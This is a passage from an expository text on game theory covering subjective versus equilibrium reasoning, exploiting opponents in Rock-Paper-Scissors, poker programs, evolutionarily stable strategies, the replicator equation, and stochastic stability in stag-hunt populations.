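Kadane and Larkey also thought that some of the usual distinctions between games lose their importance. A player who has probabilities for what everyone else will do faces the same kind of calculation with one opponent or ten, and whether or not the game is zero-sum. Repetition matters more than in conventional theory, presumably because earlier rounds supply evidence and her own moves can change what the others do later. *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models* (Erev and Roth, 2007) describes an experiment in which groups of four people played 300 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the last 50 rounds, those who kept the same partner cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 15% for those who got a randomly chosen partner each round.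 A newcomer would have needed very different expectations about the other players in the two conditions, even though the payoff table was the same.

Harsanyi's objection in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) concerned players' beliefs, not the principle of maximising expected utility. Hammond's *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games* (1996) describes him as a consistent advocate of that principle in both ethics and game theory. Harsanyi argued that normative solution concepts describe what it means to act rationally when all the players expect one another to act rationally, and that a player who rejects them ignores the information that her opponents are rational and expect the same of her. He added that these concepts can help players form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect complete rationality.

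Larrouy and Lecouteux (2017), in *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*, quote both sides of the contrast. Kadane and Larkey wanted economists to investigate where prior beliefs "come from" and suggested looking to cognitive psychology, whereas Harsanyi wanted to know how to choose the probabilities "in a rational manner".

Kadane and Larkey start from the premise that a player should maximise expected utility against her opponents. One worry is that offering her bets to find out her probabilities for an opponent's move changes her options in the game, so the opponent may change his move. Bets on rain don't have this problem because they don't affect the rain. Hammond avoids it in games by imagining a copy of the player who bets on the others' moves from outside the game and can't affect anyone's payoffs but her own. The copy's bets reveal her probabilities, and the player should act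 on the same ones because the two are identical. This supports the premise but doesn't tell the player what to believe about her opponents, although Hammond suggests giving some probability to at least every rationalizable strategy.

Harsanyi's charge that Kadane and Larkey discard information is weaker than it looks. If a player knows that her opponent is rational and expects her to be rational too, Kadane and Larkey would want her to use that knowledge like any other evidence. They deny only that she can assume it. Even when the assumption is true, it often does little to narrow her choice. Common knowledge of rationality rules out no strategy in the stag hunt or in Rock-Paper-Scissors, so Harsanyi also needed a theory of which equilibrium rational players would choose.

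Aumann later tried to build mutual expectations of rationality into the players' beliefs by assuming a common prior. Larrouy and Lecouteux object that the theorist then works backwards, finding an equilibrium and constructing beliefs that would make it rational. A player can't use those beliefs to decide what to do, since they already include her decision. This makes deliberation "vacuous", they say, using Levi's word. They propose instead that a player forms beliefs by imagining herself in her opponent's place and simulating his reasoning. This gives her a way to form beliefs before she decides, but they may be mistaken. A hunter who would go after the stag may assume that her partner would too, when he always picks the option with the best worst case.

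The argument continued in 1983, when Roth and Schoumaker's *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* revisited the issues in light of some experimental results. *Note—On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann* (1983) called the two approaches "virtually first cousins" but warned managers that their differences were substantive.

Kadane and Larkey (1983), in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts*, argued more broadly that researchers often confuse statements about how people decide with statements about how they should, and that this damages both the predictions and the advice. They thought that poor methods of testing models sustained the confusion, and that the confusion in turn made testing harder. For example, a theorist might predict equilibrium play, find that people don't play it, and reply that the model was about ideally rational players.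 If he then advises a client to play her part of the equilibrium because the others will play theirs, he is relying on the prediction he withdrew. The economist Martin Shubik responded in the same issue with a short *Comment on "The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts"* (1983).

### What it costs to exploit an opponent

Suppose a player of the lopsided Rock-Paper-Scissors game knows that her opponent will throw Rock. Paper earns her 0.5 a round and the equilibrium mixture earns 0, so Kadane and Larkey would advise her to throw Paper. Harsanyi could agree, because his theory covers only rational players who expect each other to be rational, and someone who always throws Rock is not one. But this means his theory offers the least help against exploitable opponents, where good advice would gain a player the most.

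Suppose her opponent is the kind of player Harsanyi had in mind, and she expects him to play the equilibrium mixture. Randomising then helps her only as protection in case she is wrong about him.

She gives up that protection if she commits to a single throw, and the risk depends heavily on which throw she picks:

| She expects | She throws | Gain if she is right | Loss if he throws the move that beats hers | She needs to be more confident than |
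|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Paper | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1/6 |
| Scissors | Rock | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Paper | Scissors | 0.1 | 1 | 10/11 |

The last column assumes that he throws either the move she expects or the one that beats hers. For example, if he throws Rock with probability q and Scissors otherwise, Paper earns her 0.5q − 0.1(1 − q), which is positive when q is above 1/6. So a weak suspicion that he will throw Rock is enough to justify trying to exploit it, but she should be almost certain that he will throw Paper before trying to exploit that.

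She can also compromise by throwing Paper half the time and using the equilibrium mixture the other half, which earns her 0.25 a round against Rock and loses at most 0.05. But she can't exploit him without some risk, since only the equilibrium mixture guarantees her 0 against every opponent.

A strict follower of Kadane and Larkey wouldn't treat safety as a separate goal. If she worries that her opponent might notice and switch, she would include that possibility in her probabilities. Over a long match, though, she would need probabilities for how he will react to everything she might do. Few people could write such beliefs down, and an opponent may throw Rock a few times just to mislead her. The equilibrium mixture avoids both problems because she can play it without predicting what he will do.

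### Rock-Paper-Scissors tournaments

Shoham and colleagues say that someone who played the equilibrium in a Rock-Paper-Scissors tournament would not win. In the ordinary game, the equilibrium is to choose each throw with probability one third. Their example is a championship in Toronto in October 2005 with 495 entrants. The winner, a lawyer named Andrew Bergel, said that he read his competitors' minds and did not plan his throws before meeting them.

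This is weak evidence, and Shoham and colleagues admit to some humour in using it. Someone who randomises evenly has an even chance in every match, whatever her opponent does. In a straight knockout with 495 entrants, she would have to win about nine matches, so her chance of the title would be about 1 in 500. If nobody had any skill, every entrant would have the same chance, and the winner would still have an explanation for his success.

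Computer tournaments provide a better test because programs can play one another thousands of times. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) studies 43 programs from two competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. Twenty-five were entries and 18 were seed programs, such as one that always throws Rock. Each match lasted 1,000 throws, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, and each pair of programs played 1,000 matches.

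The program that throws at random averaged 0.2 points a match, which put it 27th out of 43. The winners of the two competitions, Greenberg and Iocaine Powder, averaged 288 and 255. The random program was the safest, however. No other program beat it by more than 1.2 points a match on average, and even that margin was due to chance, since no program has an edge against it in the long run. Lanctot and colleagues also scored each program by subtracting its worst average defeat from its average result. The random program came 17th on this score, while RussRocker4, which averaged 172 points but lost to one opponent by 530 a match, came 29th.

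The two winners exploited other programs while losing little to any opponent. No program in the population beat Greenberg by more than 3.6 points a match, or Iocaine Powder by more than 5. Iocaine Powder runs several methods of predicting the opponent, including frequency counts and searches for repeated patterns. For each prediction, it works out a reply, a reply to an opponent that anticipates the first reply, and so on, and then uses whichever approach would have done best so far. One of its predictors guesses at random, so it can fall back on random play against a stronger opponent.

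These figures cover only the opponents in the population. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learning algorithms to beat each of the 43 programs, the programs' worst defeats grew from an average of 316 points to 420. Neither winner has a guarantee close to that of minimax.

Lanctot and colleagues also tested newer methods. R-NaD, which aims for equilibrium, did about as well as throwing at random. They described its strategy as hard to exploit but unable to exploit others. A different learner, which trained partly against the 43 programs and partly against a copy of itself, averaged 258 points and lost by no more than 11 to any program. Some of the benefit of training against the programs carries over to unfamiliar opponents. An agent trained against only 33 of the programs averaged 120 to 130 points against the other ten, compared with about 220 for one trained against all 43.

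How much a player gains from exploiting opponents depends on who else enters. A language model with 70 billion parameters, which guessed its opponent's next throw and played the move that beats it, averaged 201 points. About two-thirds of that came from the six lowest-ranked programs. The entrants in the original competitions knew some of their opponents would be weak, so they had good reason to try to exploit them. They would have had much less reason to do so in a tournament made up entirely of programs like Greenberg.

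### The traveller's dilemma

In the traveller's dilemma, two people who have lost identical items each claim compensation. Both receive the lower of the two claims, but whoever claimed less also gets a reward R, and the other pays a penalty of the same size. Vecon Lab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* (2025), a guide to running the game in class, explains that if both players would make the same claim, each wants to undercut the other. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to claim the minimum, whatever the size of R.

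Here Harsanyi's information would settle the matter. Suppose claims can be any whole number of cents from 80 to 200, and R is at least 2. Claiming 200 is never a best response. Once both players know that neither will claim 200, claiming 199 is never a best response either, and the same reasoning rules out every other claim above 80. Common knowledge of rationality therefore implies the equilibrium.

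Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt ran this version in a laboratory in 1999, with values of R from 5 to 80 cents. According to Vecon Lab's summary, claims converged towards the equilibrium when R was high but could stay far from it when R was low. The size of the penalty strongly affected people's behaviour, although it does not change the equilibrium.

A player with realistic beliefs has good reason to pay attention to R. Suppose she thinks that her partner will claim either 200 or 80, and she is choosing between 199 and 80. With R at 5, claiming 199 earns her 204 if he claims 200 and 75 if he claims 80, while claiming 80 earns her 85 or 80. She should claim 199 if she thinks there is more than a 4% chance that he will claim 200. With R at 80, claiming 199 earns her 279 or nothing, while claiming 80 earns her 160 or 80, so she should claim 199 only if she thinks that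 chance is more than 40%. Recommending the minimum claim is therefore much worse advice when R is 5 than when it is 80.

*Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma* separates the effect of a player's own reward and penalty from the effect of her partner's by varying the two independently. Changing only the player's own affected claims as much as changing both. When her own were low, raising her partner's still led her to claim less. People seem to respond mainly to what they themselves stand to lose, and to think about the other player's incentives when they have little at stake themselves. Kadane and Larkey wanted players to know this sort of fact about each other.

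Harsanyi's more modest claim, that equilibrium can help a player form reasonable expectations, does better. Erev and Roth tested how well different theories predicted play in ten randomly selected constant-sum games, in which the two payoffs always add up to the same amount. They measured each theory by how many other pairs of players an observer would have to watch to predict equally well. For equilibrium, the number was 1.17. For a simple learning model in which players favour whatever has earned more lately, it was 16.7, even though the model's settings came from a separate study of individual decisions.

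### Poker and the two-player case

Poker programs provide the best evidence on the other side. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes Libratus, which played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four top professionals over 20 days. According to *Communications of the ACM*, it won by 14.7 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per 100 hands. Claudico, an earlier program from the same group, had lost to professionals.

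Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to solve directly. Libratus first played against itself to compute an approximate equilibrium for a simplified version of the game, which treated similar bets and similar hands as the same. In the later stages of a hand, Libratus solved a more detailed version of what remained, in a way that limited how much an opponent could gain from the change in strategy. It also tracked opponents' moves that the simplified version had left out, to decide where to add detail. It used what it learned from opponents only to repair its own strategy, not to exploit their habits.

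An equilibrium strategy only breaks even at Rock-Paper-Scissors because every throw earns the same against it, so an opponent can't make a mistake. It can win much more at poker, where opponents have many ways to make mistakes. Brown and Sandholm give the example of a two and a seven of different suits, the worst starting hand, which a player should fold because anything else loses more on average. Someone who keeps playing such hands loses money to an equilibrium player, even if that player never notices the habit.

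In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game on average, and an opponent's mistakes can only add to it. With three players the guarantee disappears, even if the payoffs still add up to zero. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three toss fair coins, they are in equilibrium and break even on average. But if two of them secretly agree to show the same side, the third differs from them half the time and loses an average of 1 per round, even though she is still playing her equilibrium strategy. Brown and Sandholm note that two-player poker avoids this kind of collusion, and also avoids the problem of a bad player making a mediocre one look good.

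In 2019 the same two researchers reported that another program, Pluribus, had beaten professionals at six-player poker. This shows that strategies computed through self-play can succeed where theory offers no guarantee, but the evidence is a record of wins, which can mislead even in two-player games. For example, Lanctot and colleagues cite work in which researchers found strategies that beat professional-strength Go programs.

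"Throw Paper" combines a norm, to maximise your expected payoff, with a factual assumption about what the opponent will do. If he throws Scissors, the advice fails but the norm still holds. Equilibrium advice also rests on a factual assumption when it relies on the other players to play their part, as in the stag hunt. In a two-player zero-sum game it needs no such assumption, but then it guarantees only the value of the game. Advice to defect in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't need one either. Advice to claim 80 cents does, and observing what people actually claim can show that the advice is wrong.

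## Which strategies survive in a population

Nash's mass-action interpretation replaced reasoning players with populations that learn from experience, but it assumed that their behaviour settles down. Evolutionary game theory models that process to find which behaviour lasts when successful strategies spread. The individuals in these models can be very simple. In *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, Mailath (1998) writes that they act as if the world were stationary, even though their own learning keeps changing it, and ignore any effect they have on what others do later. This makes sense only in a large population, since people in a small group would notice their own influence. Mailath still considers learning the best available justification for Nash equilibrium.

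A strategy can survive in the sense that it resists newcomers, recovers from a disturbance, or prevails over a very long time. Some strategies survive in one sense but not another.

### Resisting invasion

In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price defined an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, as one that a small group of mutants cannot displace once everyone else plays it. In their setting, animals inherit their strategies and meet in random pairs, and the payoffs represent reproductive success. Write E(S, T) for the payoff to an animal that plays S against one that plays T. Then S is an ESS if every other strategy T does worse against S than S itself does,

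E(T, S) < E(S, S),

or does equally well against S but worse than S against T,

E(T, S) = E(S, S) and E(T, T) < E(S, T).

While mutants playing T are rare, almost every animal meets an S-player, so each strategy's success depends mostly on how well it does against S. If S and T do equally well against S, the occasional meetings with mutants make the difference, and S must do better than T in those to resist invasion.

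The standard example is Hawk-Dove. Two animals compete for a resource worth V. A Hawk fights for it, while a Dove displays but retreats if attacked. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning V or suffering an injury that costs C. Two Doves get V/2 each on average. With V = 2 and C = 4, the payoffs to the row animal are:

| | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
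| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Neither pure strategy is an ESS, because a Hawk among Doves gets 2 while the Doves get 1 from each other, and a Dove among Hawks gets 0 while the Hawks get −1 from each other. If every animal plays Hawk half the time, Hawk earns (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5 and Dove earns (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. Any mutant therefore does as well against the mixture as the mixture does against itself, so the mixture is an ESS only if it also meets the second condition. Against a mutant that plays Hawk with probability h, the mixture earns 1.5 − 2h, while the mutant earns 1 − 2h² against itself. The difference is 2(h − ½)², which is positive for every h except ½, so the mixture is an ESS. In general, when the loss from injury, C, exceeds the value of the resource, V, the stable probability of playing Hawk is V/C.

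Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium strategy, because both conditions require that no strategy does better against S than S does, but not every Nash equilibrium strategy is an ESS. In a stag hunt where a shared stag is worth 3 and a hare 2, stag and hare both earn 2 if everyone hunts stag with probability 2/3, so this is an equilibrium. A mutant that always hunts stag also earns 2 against the others, but it earns 3 against another mutant, where the mixed strategy would earn only about 2.67, so the mutants spread.

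Some games have no ESS, including the lopsided Rock-Paper-Scissors game. Only its equilibrium mixture could qualify, but every strategy averages zero both against that mixture and against itself. A mutant that always throws Paper therefore does as well as everyone else, whether the opponent is a mutant or not, so nothing drives it out or helps it spread.

An ESS is even harder to find when players have different roles. Reinhard Selten proved in 1980, as Mailath explains, that if players can tell which role they are in, only a strict equilibrium can be an ESS, meaning one in which each player has exactly one best response. Suppose buyers have two equally good responses to what sellers do, and everyone uses the first when buying except a few mutants, who use the second. Buyers never trade with buyers, so the second response is never played against itself, and the mutants earn the same as everyone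 else however common they become. Most games in which players take turns have no strict equilibrium, and therefore no ESS, because a player's payoff stays the same when she changes her plans for situations that never arise.

### The replicator equation

An ESS is defined without any account of how a population changes over time. The simplest such account is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. Each individual now plays a pure strategy, and xᵢ is the share of the population that plays strategy i. The equation is

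dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [E(i, x) − E(x, x)].

The left side is the rate of change of xᵢ, the share of strategy i. E(i, x) is the average payoff to strategy i when opponents come at random from the current population x, and E(x, x) is the average payoff across the whole population. The difference in brackets is the strategy's proportional growth rate, which is positive if the strategy does better than average and negative if it does worse. The factor xᵢ appears because a strategy spreads when individuals who already use it reproduce or are imitated.

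Suppose a population of 100 animals contains 20 Hawks and 80 Doves. If we ignore that no animal can meet itself, a Hawk earns 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2 = 1.4 on average, and a Dove earns 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The population average is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.92. The Hawks' share therefore grows at a rate of 0.2 × (1.4 − 0.92) = 0.096, and the Doves' share shrinks at the same rate. Over a tenth of a unit of time, the Hawks' share rises from 20% to about 21%, which is one more Hawk. The growth stops when half the population are Hawks.

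The equation also describes a population that learns by imitation. Suppose each person occasionally looks at another person chosen at random and, if that person's strategy has a higher payoff, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. People then move from strategy j to a better strategy i at a rate proportional to xᵢxⱼ times the difference in payoff. Subtracting departures from arrivals for each strategy gives the replicator equation. Nobody has to know the payoff table, work out a best response or understand why a strategy succeeds.

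### Rest points, stable points and equilibria

A rest point is a population in which no strategy's share is changing. Every symmetric Nash equilibrium is a rest point of the replicator equation, because all the strategies in use earn the same amount and therefore the average. But many rest points are not equilibria. An all-Dove population never changes, even though a Hawk would earn twice as much, because there is no Hawk to reproduce or to copy.

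A small disturbance is enough to move the population away from that rest point. If an unused strategy would earn more than the average, it would also do so in nearby populations, so a few individuals who start using it will multiply. A stable rest point, one from which small disturbances do not lead far away, must therefore be a Nash equilibrium. Mailath considers this the first major message of evolutionary game theory. It supports Nash's mass-action reading and also explains why stable behaviour has to be an equilibrium when nobody is reasoning about the game.

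A rest point is asymptotically stable if the population also returns to it after any small enough disturbance. Taylor and Jonker, and later Christopher Zeeman, showed that every ESS has this property under the replicator equation. To see why, let p be the ESS and follow the quantity

L = Σ pᵢ log xᵢ,

which is highest when the population x equals p. By the replicator equation, L changes at the rate E(p, x) − E(x, x). This is how much better p would do than the population average, and it is positive in every population close enough to p, since each of them amounts to p with a small invasion. L therefore keeps rising until the population is back at p. In Hawk-Dove, the rate is the 2(h − ½)² calculated earlier, with h now standing for the share of Hawks.

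In the lopsided Rock-Paper-Scissors game the same rate is always zero, so L stays constant and a disturbed population circles the equilibrium without ever returning to it. The equilibrium is therefore stable but not asymptotically stable.

Mailath also notes that some asymptotically stable points are not ESSs, so resistance to invasion and recovery from disturbance are not quite the same. The two coincide if individuals can inherit or learn mixed strategies.

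Roles can change the outcome. Mailath retells Hawk-Dove as a story about bold and cautious traders, who may meet on neutral ground or in one trader's shop. On neutral ground, the population settles at half bold and half cautious. In a shop, owners and visitors can behave differently, and the half-and-half equilibrium is no longer stable. With the payoffs above, suppose that 55% of owners become bold. A visitor then averages 0.35 from being bold and 0.45 from being cautious, so visitors become more cautious, which increases the owners' advantage from being bold. Eventually, the convention is that owners are bold and visitors are cautious. If visitors had become slightly bolder first, the opposite convention would have emerged. Both conventions are strict equilibria, and when each role has its own population, only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable under the replicator equation.

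The stag hunt has two such equilibria even without roles. With the payoffs of 3 and 2, everyone ends up hunting stag if more than two-thirds of the population do so at the start, and hare if fewer do. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing the population's starting mix as well as the payoffs.

### Whether selection removes bad strategies

Selection under the replicator equation eliminates strictly dominated strategies, which is the least we would expect if selection works like rationality. The ratio of two strategies' shares, xᵢ/xⱼ, has a relative growth rate equal to the difference between their payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector earns 1 more than a cooperator whatever the mixture in the population, so the ratio of defectors to cooperators grows like eᵗ. If defectors start as 1% of the population, they reach 50% after about 4.6 units of time and 99% after about 9.2.

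The same method works when only a mixture dominates a strategy. Earlier we saw a game in which a coin toss between Left and Right earns 1.5 while Middle earns 1. The geometric mean of the shares of Left and Right grows relative to the share of Middle at a rate of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so Middle disappears. Once a dominated strategy has almost disappeared, any strategy that is dominated in the remaining game disappears too. Imitation can thus produce the same iterated elimination that rational players carry out by reasoning about each other.

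The replicator equation's forecast can still be poor. In the traveller's dilemma, the equation eventually eliminates every claim except the minimum, but people went on claiming much more when the penalty was small. Their behaviour is evidence against this forecast too, at least over the length of an experiment.

Weakly dominated strategies can survive more easily. A strategy is weakly dominated if another never does worse and sometimes does better. In a simplified ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder either 5 or 1 out of 10. Some responders refuse the low offer, which leaves both players with nothing. Accepting weakly dominates refusing. Suppose 90% of proposers initially offer 5 and 30% of responders would accept 1. A low offer earns the proposer 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on average, compared with 5 from an even split, so low offers quickly die out. As low offers become rarer, responders who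 would refuse them lose less on average. If each population follows its own replicator equation, the share of responders who would accept 1 rises only to about 31%.

The responders' refusal resembles the buyer's empty threat to reject a price of 2 dollars, which subgame perfection rules out. Selection has little effect on such a threat when nobody tests it. Mailath reports that John Gale, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson used this difference in learning speeds in 1995 to explain why people in experiments reject offers as high as 30 cents out of a dollar. These equilibria are somewhat fragile, because small random changes could gradually increase the share of responders who would accept low offers, and once it passed 5/9, low offers would pay better and take over. But if responders also drift even very slightly between the two plans for reasons unrelated to payoff, that drift can keep the population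 near the even split.

### Dominated strategies that persist

The result for strictly dominated strategies depends on how people switch. Under the replicator equation they can only copy strategies they see others using. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, studied rules that also let people discover unused ones. They proved that strictly dominated strategies survive in some games under every rule that meets four conditions:

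- Small changes in payoffs or behaviour cause only small changes in how people switch.
- Whenever shares are changing, strategies with higher payoffs tend to grow faster.
- The population comes to rest only at Nash equilibria.
- If nobody is using a strategy that would be a best response, some people take it up, unless the population is already in equilibrium.

The replicator equation fails the last two conditions, as the population of Doves shows.

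One of Hofbauer and Sandholm's examples is a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which a win is worth 1 and a loss −2. Suppose people compare their own payoff with the payoff of every other strategy, including those nobody uses, and switch to a better one at a rate proportional to the difference. Under this rule, known as the Smith dynamic, the population keeps cycling and never settles at one-third each. They then add a "feeble twin" of Scissors, which does everything Scissors does but always earns a fixed amount less. Scissors strictly dominates the twin, so no rational player would use it.

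Suppose the twin earns 0.3 less than Scissors and almost everyone is throwing Paper, which earns about 0. Scissors then earns about 1 and the twin about 0.7, so Paper-throwers switch to the twin almost as readily as to Scissors. Those who pick the twin would gain only 0.3 by moving on to Scissors, so they switch slowly, and the cycle moves on before they have all done so. Later in the cycle, many people can again do better by switching to the twin. The twin survives because it is repeatedly better than what many people are doing, even though it is never the best choice.

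In Hofbauer and Sandholm's calculations, at least 10% of the population keeps using the twin if its disadvantage is 0.31 or less, and at least 1% does if it is 0.66 or less. These are large disadvantages in a game where a win is worth 1. If people compare the payoffs of other strategies with the population's average payoff instead of their own, the limits fall to 0.14 and 0.22.

Pure imitation prevents this because people can copy the twin only as often as they meet it, so its share always falls relative to that of Scissors. But Hofbauer and Sandholm give an example in which the twin survives under a rule that is nine-tenths imitation and one-tenth direct comparison. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, attribute the earlier results to the advantage that rare strategies have under rules that allow innovation but not under standard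 imitation. They show that some reasonable ways of imitating also favour rare strategies, or favour common ones, and that dominated strategies can then survive.

Hofbauer and Weibull (1996) showed in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies* that if growth rates satisfy a condition called convex monotonicity, all strictly dominated strategies die out, including those dominated only by a mixed strategy. When growth rates depend on current payoffs but violate this condition, dominated strategies can survive in some games from a large set of starting points.

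If people always switch to an exact best response, strictly dominated strategies disappear, because nobody switches to one. But Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that this requires extremely accurate information, since a tiny change in payoffs can change which strategy they all choose. If people slightly misjudge payoffs, the twin can again attract a substantial share of the population.

Hofbauer and Sandholm agree that anyone who notices that Scissors always does better than its twin should stop using the twin, but they don't think we can assume that people will notice in a complicated game with many participants. They also emphasise that dominated strategies survive under these rules only while behaviour keeps changing. If the population settles down, payoffs stop changing and even simple learners find the best strategies, so whether selection leads to rational behaviour depends partly on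 whether the population reaches equilibrium.

### Rare mistakes and the long run

An ESS can withstand an invasion, and an asymptotically stable population recovers from a small shock. But real populations face shocks all the time, and sooner or later several will coincide. Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 1990 that we should ask which states a population spends its time in when small shocks never stop. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as the shocks become rarer and rarer.

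*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) applied this idea to a finite population whose members occasionally make mistakes or experiment. For example, suppose twelve hunters play the stag hunt with payoffs of 3 and 2, each against all the others every round. Each hunter chooses the best response to what the others did in the previous round, except that with probability 1% she does the opposite. Hunting stag is the best response if at least 8 of the other 11 did so in the previous round, because 8/11 is more than two-thirds and 7/11 is less.

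If everyone is hunting stag and three hunters make a mistake in the same round, every hunter still sees at least eight others hunting stag, so they all hunt stag in the next round. If four make a mistake, the remaining stag hunters each see only seven others and switch to hare. The four who erred see eight and go back to stag, but because only those four are now hunting stag, everyone hunts hare in the following round. Getting back to stag is much harder, because at least nine hunters have to hunt stag by mistake in the same round.

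With a 1% chance of a mistake, four or more of the twelve err together about once in 215,000 rounds, and nine or more about once in 5 million billion. The population therefore spends over 20 billion rounds hunting hare for every round hunting stag, even though all the hunters would be better off with the stag. As mistakes become rarer, the share of time spent on the stag approaches zero.

Mailath and colleagues proved more generally that, in symmetric games with two players, two strategies and two strict symmetric equilibria, the process selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in this example is the hare. Harsanyi and Selten had compared these equilibria by asking what rational players would choose. The population model selects the risk-dominant equilibrium because upsetting it takes more simultaneous mistakes than upsetting the other one. Young published a related analysis in 1993 that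 covers larger games.

The model also suggests why cooperation may be harder in larger groups. In Mailath's example, a worker earns 3 from low effort whatever the others do. High effort earns 8 if the whole team makes it and nothing otherwise. In a team of two, a worker should make the effort when more than 37.5% of the population does. In a team of three, both colleagues have to make the effort, so the share must be above 61%. Low effort is therefore more likely to become established when teams are larger, and harder to change once it has, even though each worker earns the same from success.

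In the twelve-hunter example, hunting stag survives in two of the three senses. It is an ESS, and under the replicator equation the population returns to it after a small disturbance, but over the very long run the population spends almost no time hunting stag. A hunter who joins a population of stag hunters should still hunt stag, because the eventual collapse happens over hundreds of thousands of rounds and hardly affects what her next partner will do.

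The time this takes is a serious problem for using stochastic stability to forecast behavior. If the hunters go out once a day, a population that starts out hunting stag will keep doing so for almost 600 years on average. With 120 hunters instead of twelve, 40 of them have to make a mistake on the same day, and the wait is about 10⁴⁸ days. Over any realistic period, such a population's history predicts its behavior much better than risk dominance does.

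According to Mailath, Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that change can come much faster when people interact only with neighbours. Suppose the hunters live in a circle and each hunts only with the two next to her. If two adjacent hunters switch to hare by mistake, each has one neighbour who hunts hare, and so does the next hunter on either side. A hunter with one such neighbour gets 1.5 on average from hunting stag and 2 from hunting hare. The pair therefore keep hunting hare and their neighbours join them, so two mistakes are enough to spread the habit around the whole circle, however many hunters there are.

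### Where the mistakes come from

The selection of hare also depends on assuming that mistakes are equally likely whatever the population is doing. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, argue that this assumption is hard to defend if the mistakes represent experiments. People who already earn the game's highest payoff have little reason to try something else, while people in the worse equilibrium may experiment in the hope of reaching the better one.

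In their example, two players get 8 each if they both choose one strategy and 6 each if they both choose the other. If they choose differently, the one who chose the first strategy gets 0 and the other gets 4. When mistakes are equally likely near both equilibria, the process selects the equilibrium that pays 6. If the probability of a mistake is instead ε near that equilibrium and εᵃ near the one that pays 8, then in a large population the process selects the equilibrium that pays 8 when a is greater than 1.5.

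The same thing happens with the twelve hunters. Suppose their mistake rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 whenever nine or more of them are hunting stag. Upsetting the stag equilibrium still takes only four mistakes, but four mistakes are now less likely than nine at the original rate. The population then spends about 98% of its time hunting stag.

Bergin and Lipman also prove more generally that if mistake rates can vary freely with what the population is doing, then suitable rates, however small, can select any long-run outcome that was possible without mistakes. In a game with several strict equilibria, any of them could be the one that lasts. The number of mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium is not enough to determine which one lasts, because the outcome depends on how probable those mistakes are.

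The original result still holds in some cases. If the mistake rates in different states stay in fixed proportion as they approach zero, the same equilibrium is selected as with equal rates. Mailath adds that Lawrence Blume obtained the risk-dominant equilibrium in 1994 when the probability of a mistake depends only on the difference in payoff between the two strategies. But the first argument applies only in the limit, so it offers little reassurance about a population with fixed mistake rates, such as the twelve hunters, for whom a thousandfold difference between the rates was enough to reverse the outcome.

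Bergin and Lipman conclude that a theory of selection by mistakes needs a model of what the mistakes are and why people make them. They do not claim to know which mistake rates are realistic. To predict that the hunters will end up hunting hare, we would need to know how often they try something new when they are already eating well.

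## When learning and selection do not reach equilibrium

Adjustment always leads to equilibrium in some games but not in others. Where it does, we can predict how people end up behaving without knowing how they started. Economists who concede that equilibria are hard to compute often reply that players will reach one eventually. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, call this a common defence of the concept. The mass-action reading can also forecast behaviour only if players reach equilibrium, because Nash assumed stable frequencies without showing where they come from.

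### Games in which players do get there

Learning and selection reach equilibrium when iterated elimination of dominated strategies leaves only one profile. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, imitation removes the cooperators until everyone defects.

Learning can also reach equilibrium in potential games, where a single number, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever she alone changes strategy. The stag hunt with payoffs of 3 and 2 is an example. Let the potential be 1 when both hunt stag, 2 when both hunt hare and 0 when they differ. A hunter who switches to hare when both hunt stag loses 1, and the potential falls by 1. A stag hunter whose partner hunts hare gains 2 by switching to hare, and the potential rises by 2. Every switch that benefits the player who makes it therefore raises the potential. The potential cannot keep rising because there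 are only four strategy profiles, so hunters who take turns making such switches eventually stop. They stop only where neither would gain by switching, which is an equilibrium.

The hunters may never reach equilibrium if they both update at once. Suppose one hunts stag, the other hunts hare, and each then switches to the best response to what the other just did. They swap roles that day and every day after. They can escape this cycle if each sometimes keeps their old move by chance. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) cites Peyton Young's 2004 result that players who do this eventually reach a pure-strategy equilibrium in any game where some sequence of best-response switches by one player at a time leads to one from every profile.

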